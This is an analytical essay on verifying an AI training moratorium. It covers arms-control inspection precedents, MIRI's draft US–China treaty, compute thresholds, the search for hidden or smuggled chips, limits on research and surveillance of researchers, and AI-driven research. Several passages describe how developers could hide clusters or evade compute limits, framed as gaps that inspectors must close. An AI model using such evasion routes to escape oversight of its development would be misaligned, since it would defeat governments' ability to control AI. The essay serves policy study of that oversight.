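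Inspectors enforcing a moratorium could make ordinary visits without the exception. Congress could copy the 1998 act, list every cluster above a threshold and let inspectors choose among them at random. Officials could still surprise a company, because a judge can issue a warrant without telling the owner first. *Patel* also lets police guard a hotel's records while the hotel contests their demand, if they suspect it will alter them. A data center's operator could delete logs much faster than a hotel could rewrite its register, but inspectors who already held hashes of the logs would notice.

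Permanent monitoring is harder to justify this way. A warrant under the 1998 act states when the inspection begins and ends, but network taps and power sensors would stay in place for years. Congress might make them a condition of a license to operate a large cluster. Companies could reply that consent means little if they must give it to stay in business. Their customers might also have separate claims about their own data.

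### Inspectors and intelligence agencies

Nuclear inspectors gained broader powers after they missed a secret weapons program that Iraq ran alongside its declared nuclear program. Until the 1990s the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material that states declared. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state also declares uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site, and take samples from surfaces to look for traces of undeclared work. States can manage inspectors' access to protect commercial secrets, and about 140 states have brought the protocol into force. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends a similar path for AI, in which governments start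 with an incomplete system and give it the authority to close gaps quickly once they have the political will.

The best-known case of a government using inspectors as cover for spying also happened in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid much of this material, so UNSCOM relied on governments for intelligence and borrowed many of its experts from them. With outside help, its own inspectors intercepted the radio traffic of Iraqi units hiding weapons.

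The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American agencies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the relay system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The agencies had used it for years to listen to the Iraqi military, without telling the UN body whose work disguised the operation. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and other governments could no longer dismiss the charge as propaganda.

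UNSCOM's inspectors had already left by then. They withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq did not let them back. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. His teams could not enter Iraq until November 2002. Iraq had obstructed inspectors throughout the decade, so the spying was not the only cause of the break in inspections, but it gave Iraq a good argument for keeping them out.

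The case is especially awkward for AI verification because the agencies hid their equipment in the monitoring system. China has already questioned Nvidia over possible tracking, and it would have at least as much reason to worry about a network tap that American engineers had installed beside its best models. The proposals for simple devices that both sides can take apart address this risk.

### From chemical plants to data centers

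The chemical precedent helps most with finding and counting the hardware. The OPCW covers thousands of declared industrial sites and visits 200 a year. A moratorium with a high compute threshold would involve far fewer sites, so inspectors could visit all of them regularly. The draft AI treaty assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large ones are. Declared stocks of chips are also easy to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares the task to New START, a nuclear treaty that allowed each side 18 inspections a year to count weapons and delivery systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors jointly watch the entrances chips pass through, and expects this to be feasible within two years.

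The use of chips is harder to monitor than the use of chemical plants. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, but converting a factory usually means changing equipment, and the work leaves traces. At one Syrian site, inspectors found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products in a sample months after the Assad regime had fallen. A data center can switch from inference to training in minutes and switch back before a visit. The chips will show no sign of the change afterward, so inspectors would need continuous records.

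Managed access also lets a data center's operator hide what an AI inspector needs to see. A chemical inspector can test a pipe for nerve agent with every computer in the building off, but an AI inspector can do little more than count chips if the operator is allowed to log off the computers. The American act's exclusion of research data would cause a similar problem, since an AI company's research data may be the evidence.

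Chemical weapons can also be destroyed more conclusively than AI models. Inspectors watched states destroy more than 72,000 metric tons of declared chemical weapons, which can't be restored once burned or neutralized. But a company can delete a forbidden model in front of an inspector and still have a copy on a drive elsewhere.

AI companies also have more to lose from an inspection than chemical companies do. A rival that steals a chemical recipe must still build a factory, but one that steals model weights can use them as soon as it has enough chips. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. The United States rejected the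 proposed inspection system in 2001, and the biological treaty still has none. The paper proposes limiting data center visits to the largest clusters, where inspectors might check randomly chosen racks only for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Companies could accept that more easily, but inspectors would then have to rely on that equipment for information about what the chips had been doing.

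## A draft US–China treaty to find and monitor the world's AI chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty that combines chip tracking, data center monitoring and challenge inspections. It would ban large training runs everywhere, possibly for decades, under the joint direction of the United States and China. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist, but the text is detailed enough to show what enforcement would require of governments, AI companies and anyone who owns a few dozen AI chips.

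The idea goes back to a March 2023 essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. An open letter had just asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and Yudkowsky replied that six months was far too short. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs worldwide indefinitely, cap the compute anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every AI chip sold. The essay became best known for its claim that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

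Others soon drafted treaties with similar demands. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti helped to draft, would have banned developing AI systems above a set amount of compute. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Four MIRI researchers, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, published a revised text that November as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

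### A council of two

The countries that joined would form a coalition governed by an Executive Council, on which only the United States and China would have seats at first. The council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections, keep the register of chips and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the head could change a limit at once, for up to 30 days. Either council member could veto anything the technical body decided.

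The authors limited the council to the United States and China so that it could act quickly, and because those two countries lead in AI. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years. The treaty would therefore have to apply to everyone, although only two governments would run it.

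The other members would be consenting to rules that the United States and China could rewrite without them. They could suggest amendments and, if invited, join the council's discussions, but they could not vote. An amendment would take effect for all of them as soon as Washington and Beijing agreed on it. A country that objected could leave after 12 months' notice, but only if it first gave up or destroyed its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Amendments might also be difficult for the American president, since the Senate normally has to approve changes to a treaty.

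The version on the book's website spread power more widely. Its 15-member council consisted of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, and could decide most questions by majority vote. That would give smaller countries a say, but it would also let them outvote the United States or China on a matter both regard as central to national security. Neither seems likely to accept this.

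The two-member council weakens the treaty where it most needs to be strong, because the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection of its own sites. An inspection would require the consent of the whole council, and the revised draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Once the AI council had approved an inspection, the inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, but it could reject individual inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

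Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto challenge inspections, though a veto would look suspicious. Such inspections would therefore be voluntary between the two countries that matter most. To learn what the other was hiding, each would depend on its own intelligence agencies and on routine monitoring by the technical body, which would have to give both countries everything it learned.

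### The limits on training

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. It would also prohibit further training above 10^23 operations for models that existed before the treaty.

Developers have already passed these limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, and the authors counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, because nobody can recall published weights. The lower limit for further training is meant to stop developers from making old models much stronger.

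MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the thresholds are low because it is uncertain how much compute a dangerous model needs. According to the paper, a limit on what models can do would be preferable, but nobody can predict that reliably before training. Lu described a choice between what is easy to measure and what corresponds best to the danger. The paper opts for measuring compute, which is easier, and leaves a wide margin for error.

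To get approval for a training run, a developer would have to submit its training code and an estimate of the number of operations the run would use, and give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the data center, and both would have to approve the run in writing before it began. The code could use only methods from an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

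These rules would apply in every member country, so a French company would need signatures from an American and a Chinese official to train a model that was small by the standards of 2023. Under the earlier draft, a developer could generally start if the inspectors had not replied within 30 days. The revised text has no such deadline, so the United States or China could delay a competitor's training run by not signing.

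The technical body could exempt activities such as medicine and self-driving cars, unless a council member vetoed the exemption. The hospital group with 20,000 H100s would need an exemption to train its model on patients' records. It would probably have to let the technical body's staff look at those records, since the paper mentions health information among the data that supervision and access logs should protect. Inspectors could not take data out of the building, but the patients would still have much less privacy than under a usage report, and some of the people looking at their records might work for a foreign government.

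### What 16 H100s can do

The draft treaty would require any group of AI chips with more processing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second limit, covering any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This limit is meant to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small, undeclared sites.

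The time *t* that a cluster needs for a training run of *C* operations is

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *s* × *u*),

where *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the speed of each chip and *u* is the share of that speed a real training run achieves. Sixteen H100s at 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent utilization perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. The authors assume 50 percent utilization and a less precise kind of arithmetic that doubles the chips' speed, which shortens these times to 7.3 days and two years.

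The table gives the times for other clusters at 40 percent utilization. The last column gives the number of days after the treaty takes effect by which clusters of that size are expected to be under monitoring, according to the draft's appendix on finding chips.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Monitored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |
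| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 3 days | 9 to 10 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 9 to 10 months | 79 years | Never |

Under the draft's faster assumptions, a cluster of 1,000 chips would finish a prohibited run in about 12 days, one of 100 chips in 117 days and one of 16 in two years. The draft's deadlines fall close to these times, so inspectors should find most hidden clusters before, or soon after, those clusters could break the ban. The largest clusters could break it on the first day, so inspectors would need to be at those sites when the treaty took effect.

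The limits as drafted would pose little risk to hobbyists. MIRI's *Summary* puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so a home computer would need two to eight years to reach even 10^22 operations, which nobody would do by accident.

University laboratories are closer to the chip limit. A well-funded one has about 16 H100s, according to MIRI. It could keep its chips and train small models without telling anyone, but it would need American and Chinese approval to use all of them on one model for more than 18 days. Chips in the same building also count together, so three departments with one eight-chip server each would have a covered cluster between them. They would probably have to move the servers to a monitored data center and use them remotely. MIRI considers this a modest burden because many researchers already work through the cloud. The burden would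 be heavier for a team that keeps its own machines because its data is confidential.

A small AI company would lose more. With 100 H100s, it would need approval for any training run longer than about three days, and it could never train a new general-purpose model as large as those its competitors had released before the treaty. Companies that only adapt existing models could continue, within the lower cap on further training.

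Chips are also getting faster while the limit stays the same. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has the processing power of about 18 H100s, so a single server would bring its owner under the treaty. As more people buy these servers, the treaty would cover more owners.

The owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could exceed the treaty's limit on further training of old models, 10^23 operations, in about six months, or in 73 days on the paper's assumptions. This gap is smaller for the largest models, because the cluster does not have enough memory to retrain them fully.

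Better algorithms would weaken all the limits. The authors cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. After five years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21, and 16 H100s could train it in a week. A MIRI blog post from December 2025 suggests that the compute needed to match existing models might fall sixtyfold in a year. If so, after one year 16 H100s could match the 10^24-operation model with a month of training. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods and chip design. Without those restrictions, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the authors doubt is possible and think would be wrong.

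### Finding chips that already exist

The draft gives each country 120 days to find its covered clusters, list them and move them into declared facilities. But the appendix's estimate for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips is up to two years.

Owners would first be legally required to report their chips. Officials would then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. A company that had bought 500 chips and reported 300 would have to explain what happened to the other 200. Officials could easily trace universities' purchases in the same way.

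Large clusters would be hard to leave out of the reports. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations and transmission lines that supply so much power, and the heat leaving the building. Somebody could try to hide a data center in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so the authors would send inspectors to sites such as aluminum smelters and desalination plants. They think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters as small as about 10,000 chips.

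A cluster of 100 H100s uses only 70 kilowatts, and one of 16 about 11 kilowatts, so neither would stand out from ordinary businesses by its power use. The appendix proposes finding such clusters through police work. Officers would interview the technicians who install and cool servers, watch the black market and the repair trade, and pose as chip buyers or sellers in sting operations. Governments could also pay owners to hand over chips, subsidize electricity at the monitored sites, and buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret.

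In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that finding the big data centers was definitely feasible but that he was unsure about the small ones. At the time, his team was considering a limit of only eight H100s. The choice of limit affects liberty as well as feasibility. Officials can find 10,000 chips by looking at power lines, but to find 20 they would have to question people, pay informants and work undercover. Those 20 chips would have to train a model for about four years to break the ban on training. A government that cared about privacy might reasonably choose not to search for clusters of fewer than 100 chips, at least while training still required so much compute.

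Smuggled chips are a more urgent problem. The authors estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records for these chips might lead only to a shell company in Malaysia. Even 1,000 hidden chips could perform 10^24 operations in a month. The United States would have to rely on Chinese police to find them, and Chinese officials might not want to reveal who had bought them. The authors point out that monitoring new chips does not solve this, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total.

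Each government would also have to believe that the other was searching honestly. Foreign inspectors would accompany police, watch chips being moved, check samples of sales records and visit sites that used unusual amounts of power. Scher still worried that each government would hide some chips before the inspectors came because it expected the other to do the same. To encourage insiders to report hidden chips, the draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad.

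New chips would be easier to follow. Inspectors would track them from the factory to a declared data center, and any factory without monitoring would have to stop making AI chips. Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, whose government China does not recognize. The paper suggests copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which the IAEA inspects under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell no AI chips to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join. The council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no member could build up a stock and then leave.

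### The laws each country would need

Each member state would have to pass laws that bind its companies, universities and citizens. The most basic law would ban training above the limits, set penalties and let authorities stop a run in progress. A second would require developers to declare medium-sized runs in advance and show inspectors their code and data. Owners of covered clusters would have to register them, move them if necessary and update the register every 90 days. They would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and could not destroy even a broken chip without an official present.

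Governments would also need export controls against nonmembers, powers to monitor chip factories, and an agency to enforce the limits on research. Whistleblower protections would have to override secrecy clauses in employment contracts.

In the United States, the government can take private property for public use, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay the owner. The authors suggest that Congress could use this power to gather chips in monitored centers. Most of the cost would come from small clusters, since the owners of large data centers could keep their chips where they are. Owners who kept their chips but had to move them might also claim compensation, and a court would have to decide whether the move counted as a taking.

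Permanent monitoring would need a stronger legal basis than the 1998 chemical weapons act, which provides only for temporary visits. The draft cites two American industries that already work under constant inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal meat inspectors on site. These are good precedents for stationing officials in private businesses, but weaker ones for stationing foreign officials there. Nuclear and meat inspectors also don't need to read customers' data.

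The 24-hour deadline for challenge inspections could also conflict with the Fourth Amendment if Congress kept the 1998 act's requirement of a criminal search warrant when an owner refuses entry. The AI draft's article on challenge inspections, unlike the chemical treaty, makes no allowance for a country's constitution. An American president might therefore have to choose between breaking the treaty and ignoring a court.

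### From a joint statement to a treaty

The authors do not expect governments to sign all this at once. An appendix describes a six-stage path that they call hypothetical.

The proposal would begin with a joint statement in which the American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. This would build on their 2024 agreement to limit AI's control over nuclear weapons. Each country would also start tracking its own chips and pay for research on verification. The Chip Security Act would do only part of the tracking for the United States, because it covers exported chips but not those at home.

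The two governments would then set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. Once a year they would exchange confidential lists of their most important AI systems and data centers, without revealing model weights or algorithms. In the third stage they would negotiate binding limits and test ways of verifying compliance on real chips. The treaty would take effect only in the fourth stage. In the remaining stages, researchers would use the time gained by the treaty to work on making superintelligence safe, and governments would prepare for its effects on jobs and the balance of power. If they succeeded, the world would build superintelligence under supervision.

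A gradual approach has worked in arms control, and the early stages would be useful even if the later ones never came. They would do little harm to liberty, since they consist mostly of governments telling each other what they know. But the process is slow, and the authors themselves argue that delay makes a halt harder to enforce. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START nuclear treaty on and off for nine years. In that time, companies would sell many more AI chips, and the limits in the draft would become badly out of date. A government that saw a treaty coming would also have years to build a secret data center. The second half of the process would probably need a shock that made both leaders hurry.

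### Limits built into the chip

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same choke points in the chip supply chain but would build more of the enforcement into the chips themselves. Its "pause button" includes tamper-proof caps on the number of operations a chip can perform for training, and licenses that a chip needs to keep running, so the chips would stop if the authorities stopped renewing them. Registries, export controls and production caps would support these mechanisms.

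Chips that enforce their own limits could spare people much of the intrusion in MIRI's draft. They would not need inspectors beside them, and the police would have less reason to look for someone with 20 of them in a basement. They would also respond faster than a court or a council. But whoever issued the licenses would have a remote switch for a large part of the world's computing, and China has accused Nvidia of building such a switch. Ramiah and colleagues use the chemical weapons ban, which has broad membership, as a model, whereas MIRI would leave the main decisions to the US and China. A broader body would be more acceptable as the holder of the switch, but would probably act more slowly.

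The difference is partly one of timing. MIRI's draft would also let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if nobody could verify compliance, but only once engineers have made such a switch secure. MIRI cites an estimate that this would take two to five years, and thinks engineers could then refit existing chips in another one or two if governments knew where the chips were. It considered deterring withdrawal with switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, but left them out of the text. Until the technology is ready, the pause button would not work on the millions of chips that companies have already bought, and somebody would still have to find those chips. MIRI's plan is more intrusive at first, but governments could start it with existing chips.

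### Whether a ban on training is still enough

The main concession to ordinary users in MIRI's draft is that companies could continue to run existing models in monitored data centers. Inspectors would check that the chips were doing inference and not training, and would have little reason to read what customers asked. But if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could automate a substantial part of AI development, MIRI says governments would have to control inference as well, by "more invasive measures". In August 2025, MIRI thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to require this.

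As of December 2026, the part of the condition about AI development looks true or very nearly true. When the draft was written, some technology companies said that AI produced a substantial fraction of their code, and the forecasts it cited put the automation of AI research between 2028 and 2033. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. The draft does not define "substantially", and people arguably still direct the work. But the draft sets its training limits low because nobody can tell where the danger begins, and the same caution should apply to judging whether this condition is met. It is harder to say whether any current model could cause a catastrophe by being run, since that also depends on its safeguards and on who can use it.

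The 2026 versions do not adjust to this. The conference version, published in July, repeats the warning about inference word for word and still concentrates on training. MIRI's summary, from May, requires data centers to confirm that their chips are not used for prohibited "training or research". That seems to cover research by AI systems, but the summary does not explain how anyone would check it.

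The training limits have a related problem, because developers can get better answers from the same model by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that rapid growth in this use of compute could derail regulation based on training thresholds. Under the treaty, a company could give an old model ten times as many chips without starting a training run. Ruiloba Portilla examined how this affects the draft's limits in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), a study done during a MIRI fellowship that does not necessarily reflect MIRI's view.

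Controls on inference would remove much of the privacy that confidential verification methods protect. Recomputing a sample of the log can prove that a company ran a permitted model on the requests it recorded, but a person or software would have to read a request to tell whether it was for a recipe or a better training algorithm. Many AI companies already scan requests for attempts to make biological weapons, but the authors do not know how thorough this is. Under a treaty, companies would also have to scan their own researchers' requests, and officials of both governments would want to see the results.

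The council could instead forbid the most capable existing models and leave the weaker ones alone. That would protect customers' privacy better, but it would take away services they already use, and it would not work for models whose weights are public. A cluster just within the treaty's memory limit could hold a model with more than a trillion weights, at one byte per weight. The limit of 16 H100s is meant to stop people from training dangerous models. If running a dangerous model is enough to do harm, 16 H100s may be far too many, and the search for chips would have to include smaller owners.

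If the technical body cannot verify that chips are being used only for permitted activities, the draft treaty requires their owner to switch them off. Since the treaty also prohibits some research, this clause could shut down any data center where an AI system might be doing that research undetected. A rival plan, *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, addresses this problem more directly by limiting which AI systems people may run, as well as which they may build. It would also give states collective off-switches.

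In 2025, Scher called checks on AI-run research a much harder problem and gave that as a reason to hurry. The case for hurrying is stronger now because each new model makes those checks more necessary. But citizens would also have to give up more now. A government that signed the draft today could not honestly promise them both that they would keep their present AI services and that nobody would read their requests.

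## Restricting AI research and monitoring researchers

Even under a limit on chips, researchers could discover how to train the same model with fewer of them. MIRI's draft treaty therefore bans some AI research as well as large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but predicts that the limits on compute will fail without it.

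### How quickly a compute limit wears out

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *r* each year. A model that takes *C* operations today will then take

*C* / *r*^*t*

after *t* years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement had halved about every eight months, the source of the threefold yearly reduction in MIRI's draft. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At a threefold rate, 10^24 operations would become about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, barely above the level at which the treaty starts to monitor training. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink just as fast. It would be about five chips after one year and 0.6 of a chip after three, so nobody could keep even a single H100 unmonitored.

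Ho's latest estimate, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, is higher. He put the reduction at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold. The 16-chip limit would shrink to one chip after four years at the twofold rate, 14 months at the tenfold rate and less than nine months at the fiftyfold rate. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because companies often don't publish how much compute they use. Other estimates measure slightly different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites a 3.2-fold yearly gain in the efficiency of running open models. The sixtyfold figure from MIRI is for how fast developers catch up with an ability that some model already has.

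Progress can also come in jumps. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold by itself. That equals about two years of ordinary progress, and inspectors would have had little warning of it.

The value of a research ban depends on where gains in algorithmic efficiency come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger training runs. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a cap on the size of training runs would itself slow progress, and small hidden clusters would benefit less than the average yearly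 gains suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23.

Ho thinks better training data also explains much of the progress. Some of that data comes from stronger models, whose answers a smaller model can learn to imitate. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of the larger model it imitated, with 3 percent of the training compute. Strong models already exist, so developers could still use this method under a ban on new algorithms. The ban would therefore have to cover some work on data too.

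A cap on chips can't stop algorithmic research by itself. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI studied the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of them, and Barnett concluded that only very tight caps would slow such work dramatically. Inspectors could still detect the research at a later stage. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher eventually has to test them on a bigger cluster, where inspectors could notice an unfamiliar method in the training code.

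### What the draft would ban

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds: better or cheaper methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training one model across scattered sites, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient AI chips. The treaty's technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "banned" work, which every member would have to prevent.

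Research for a specific purpose would remain legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities. The draft lists medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling and robots for particular tasks. The technical body could redraw the boundaries as AI changed, but the United States or China could veto its changes.

The ban would cover support for forbidden research as well as the research itself. Governments could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or help researchers collaborate on it. The draft lets each country set its own penalties but requires them to be an effective deterrent. A footnote suggests that deliberately building superintelligence might count as a crime against humanity. Someone who made a forbidden discovery by accident could report it through a secure channel.

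### Watching the people who could break the ban

Monitoring researchers is feasible only if there are few of them. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Including chip company employees would bring the total to around a million, and including everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI would bring it to tens of millions. MIRI wants to concentrate on the first few thousand or tens of thousands.

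Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighboring fields, track where they worked, and place permanent auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies would also help, as in the search for chips, and members could not obstruct the agencies' monitoring. The International Science and Technology Center is a gentler precedent. Since 1994 it has paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and the same approach might suit AI researchers who lose their jobs because of the treaty.

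Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible measures. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. For known AI companies, he prefers automated code checks that would alert a human inspector only to a likely violation. Other measures are much more intrusive. Officials could install monitoring software on researchers' work computers, make them work in secured rooms without personal devices, or pretend to recruit them for an illegal project. Scher also includes polygraphs, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

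Most researchers would presumably obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If 10,000 people do this work today, that would leave the equivalent of 100 to 1,000. That may be enough to matter, since the head of an Amazon research lab estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge compute budget. But the lawbreakers would be scattered and would have trouble getting a large cluster.

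### When AI agents do the research

Interviews and employment records cover people, but AI now does a growing share of the research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic in October 2026 and, according to Globaia, found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speedup to AI. The systems mainly assisted researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, but they may soon do more. Also in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

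This shortens the time a compute limit stays effective. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, the compute needed would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold, and the 16-chip limit would have to drop to one chip in about 15 months to remain as effective.

The same trend makes it harder to monitor people. As long as humans direct the research, somebody knows about a secret project and could report it or reveal it in an interview. But a project that needs ten people instead of 100 has fewer potential whistleblowers. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that restrictions on human researchers become far less effective once AI can do the research alone. Scher similarly notes that a secret project now needs both experts and compute, but would then need only compute.

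Using AI to do banned research might not take much hardware. Barnett puts the weights of the best openly available models at about one terabyte, so someone could run one on a cluster within the treaty's memory limit and ask it to look for better training methods. Open models trail the best closed ones, and the cluster could run only small experiments. Still, even interviewing every former OpenAI employee would not reveal this research.

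To close this gap, Scher would extend monitoring to inference, using software that flags restricted research. But users might disguise their requests, and the software would miss research on unmonitored chips. Another option is to let chips run only approved models, but nobody can yet reliably show that a model cannot do AI research. Scher also considers preventing the development of models that can do AI research, as a bill in Congress would, for instance by limiting code to 5 percent of the training data. This is harder now that AI writes most of the code at the leading developers.

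This shift has one advantage, Scher notes, because monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. The advantage is only partial, since people write many of the requests those systems receive. The draft's approach to research could still work against projects that depend on human experts. Enforcement against automated research would depend on finding small computing clusters and monitoring what AI systems do, and both would affect many more people than monitoring a few thousand specialists.

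### Secret from the moment of its creation

The closest American precedent for a ban on research findings is the law on nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created the category "restricted data". The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified.

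Restricted data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, whereas ordinary classification starts when an official decides to protect a piece of government information. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, using only library books, could not lawfully publish it. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government only had to show that the information met the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the act required, not that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

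Only one court has directly addressed this theory. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. Morland said the information was already public. The department replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

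In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction, at the government's request, against publishing the technical material in an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build such a bomb in a basement, since it takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public and could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner.

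The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren replied that the history described events at least three years old, that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and that Congress had not specifically banned its publication. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation".

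The injunction lasted about six months. The magazine asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift it, arguing that the bomb's three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public. Other newspapers then published the information and the government gave up, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Morland's article appeared that November. No higher court decided whether Warren was right, so his ruling does not bind other courts.

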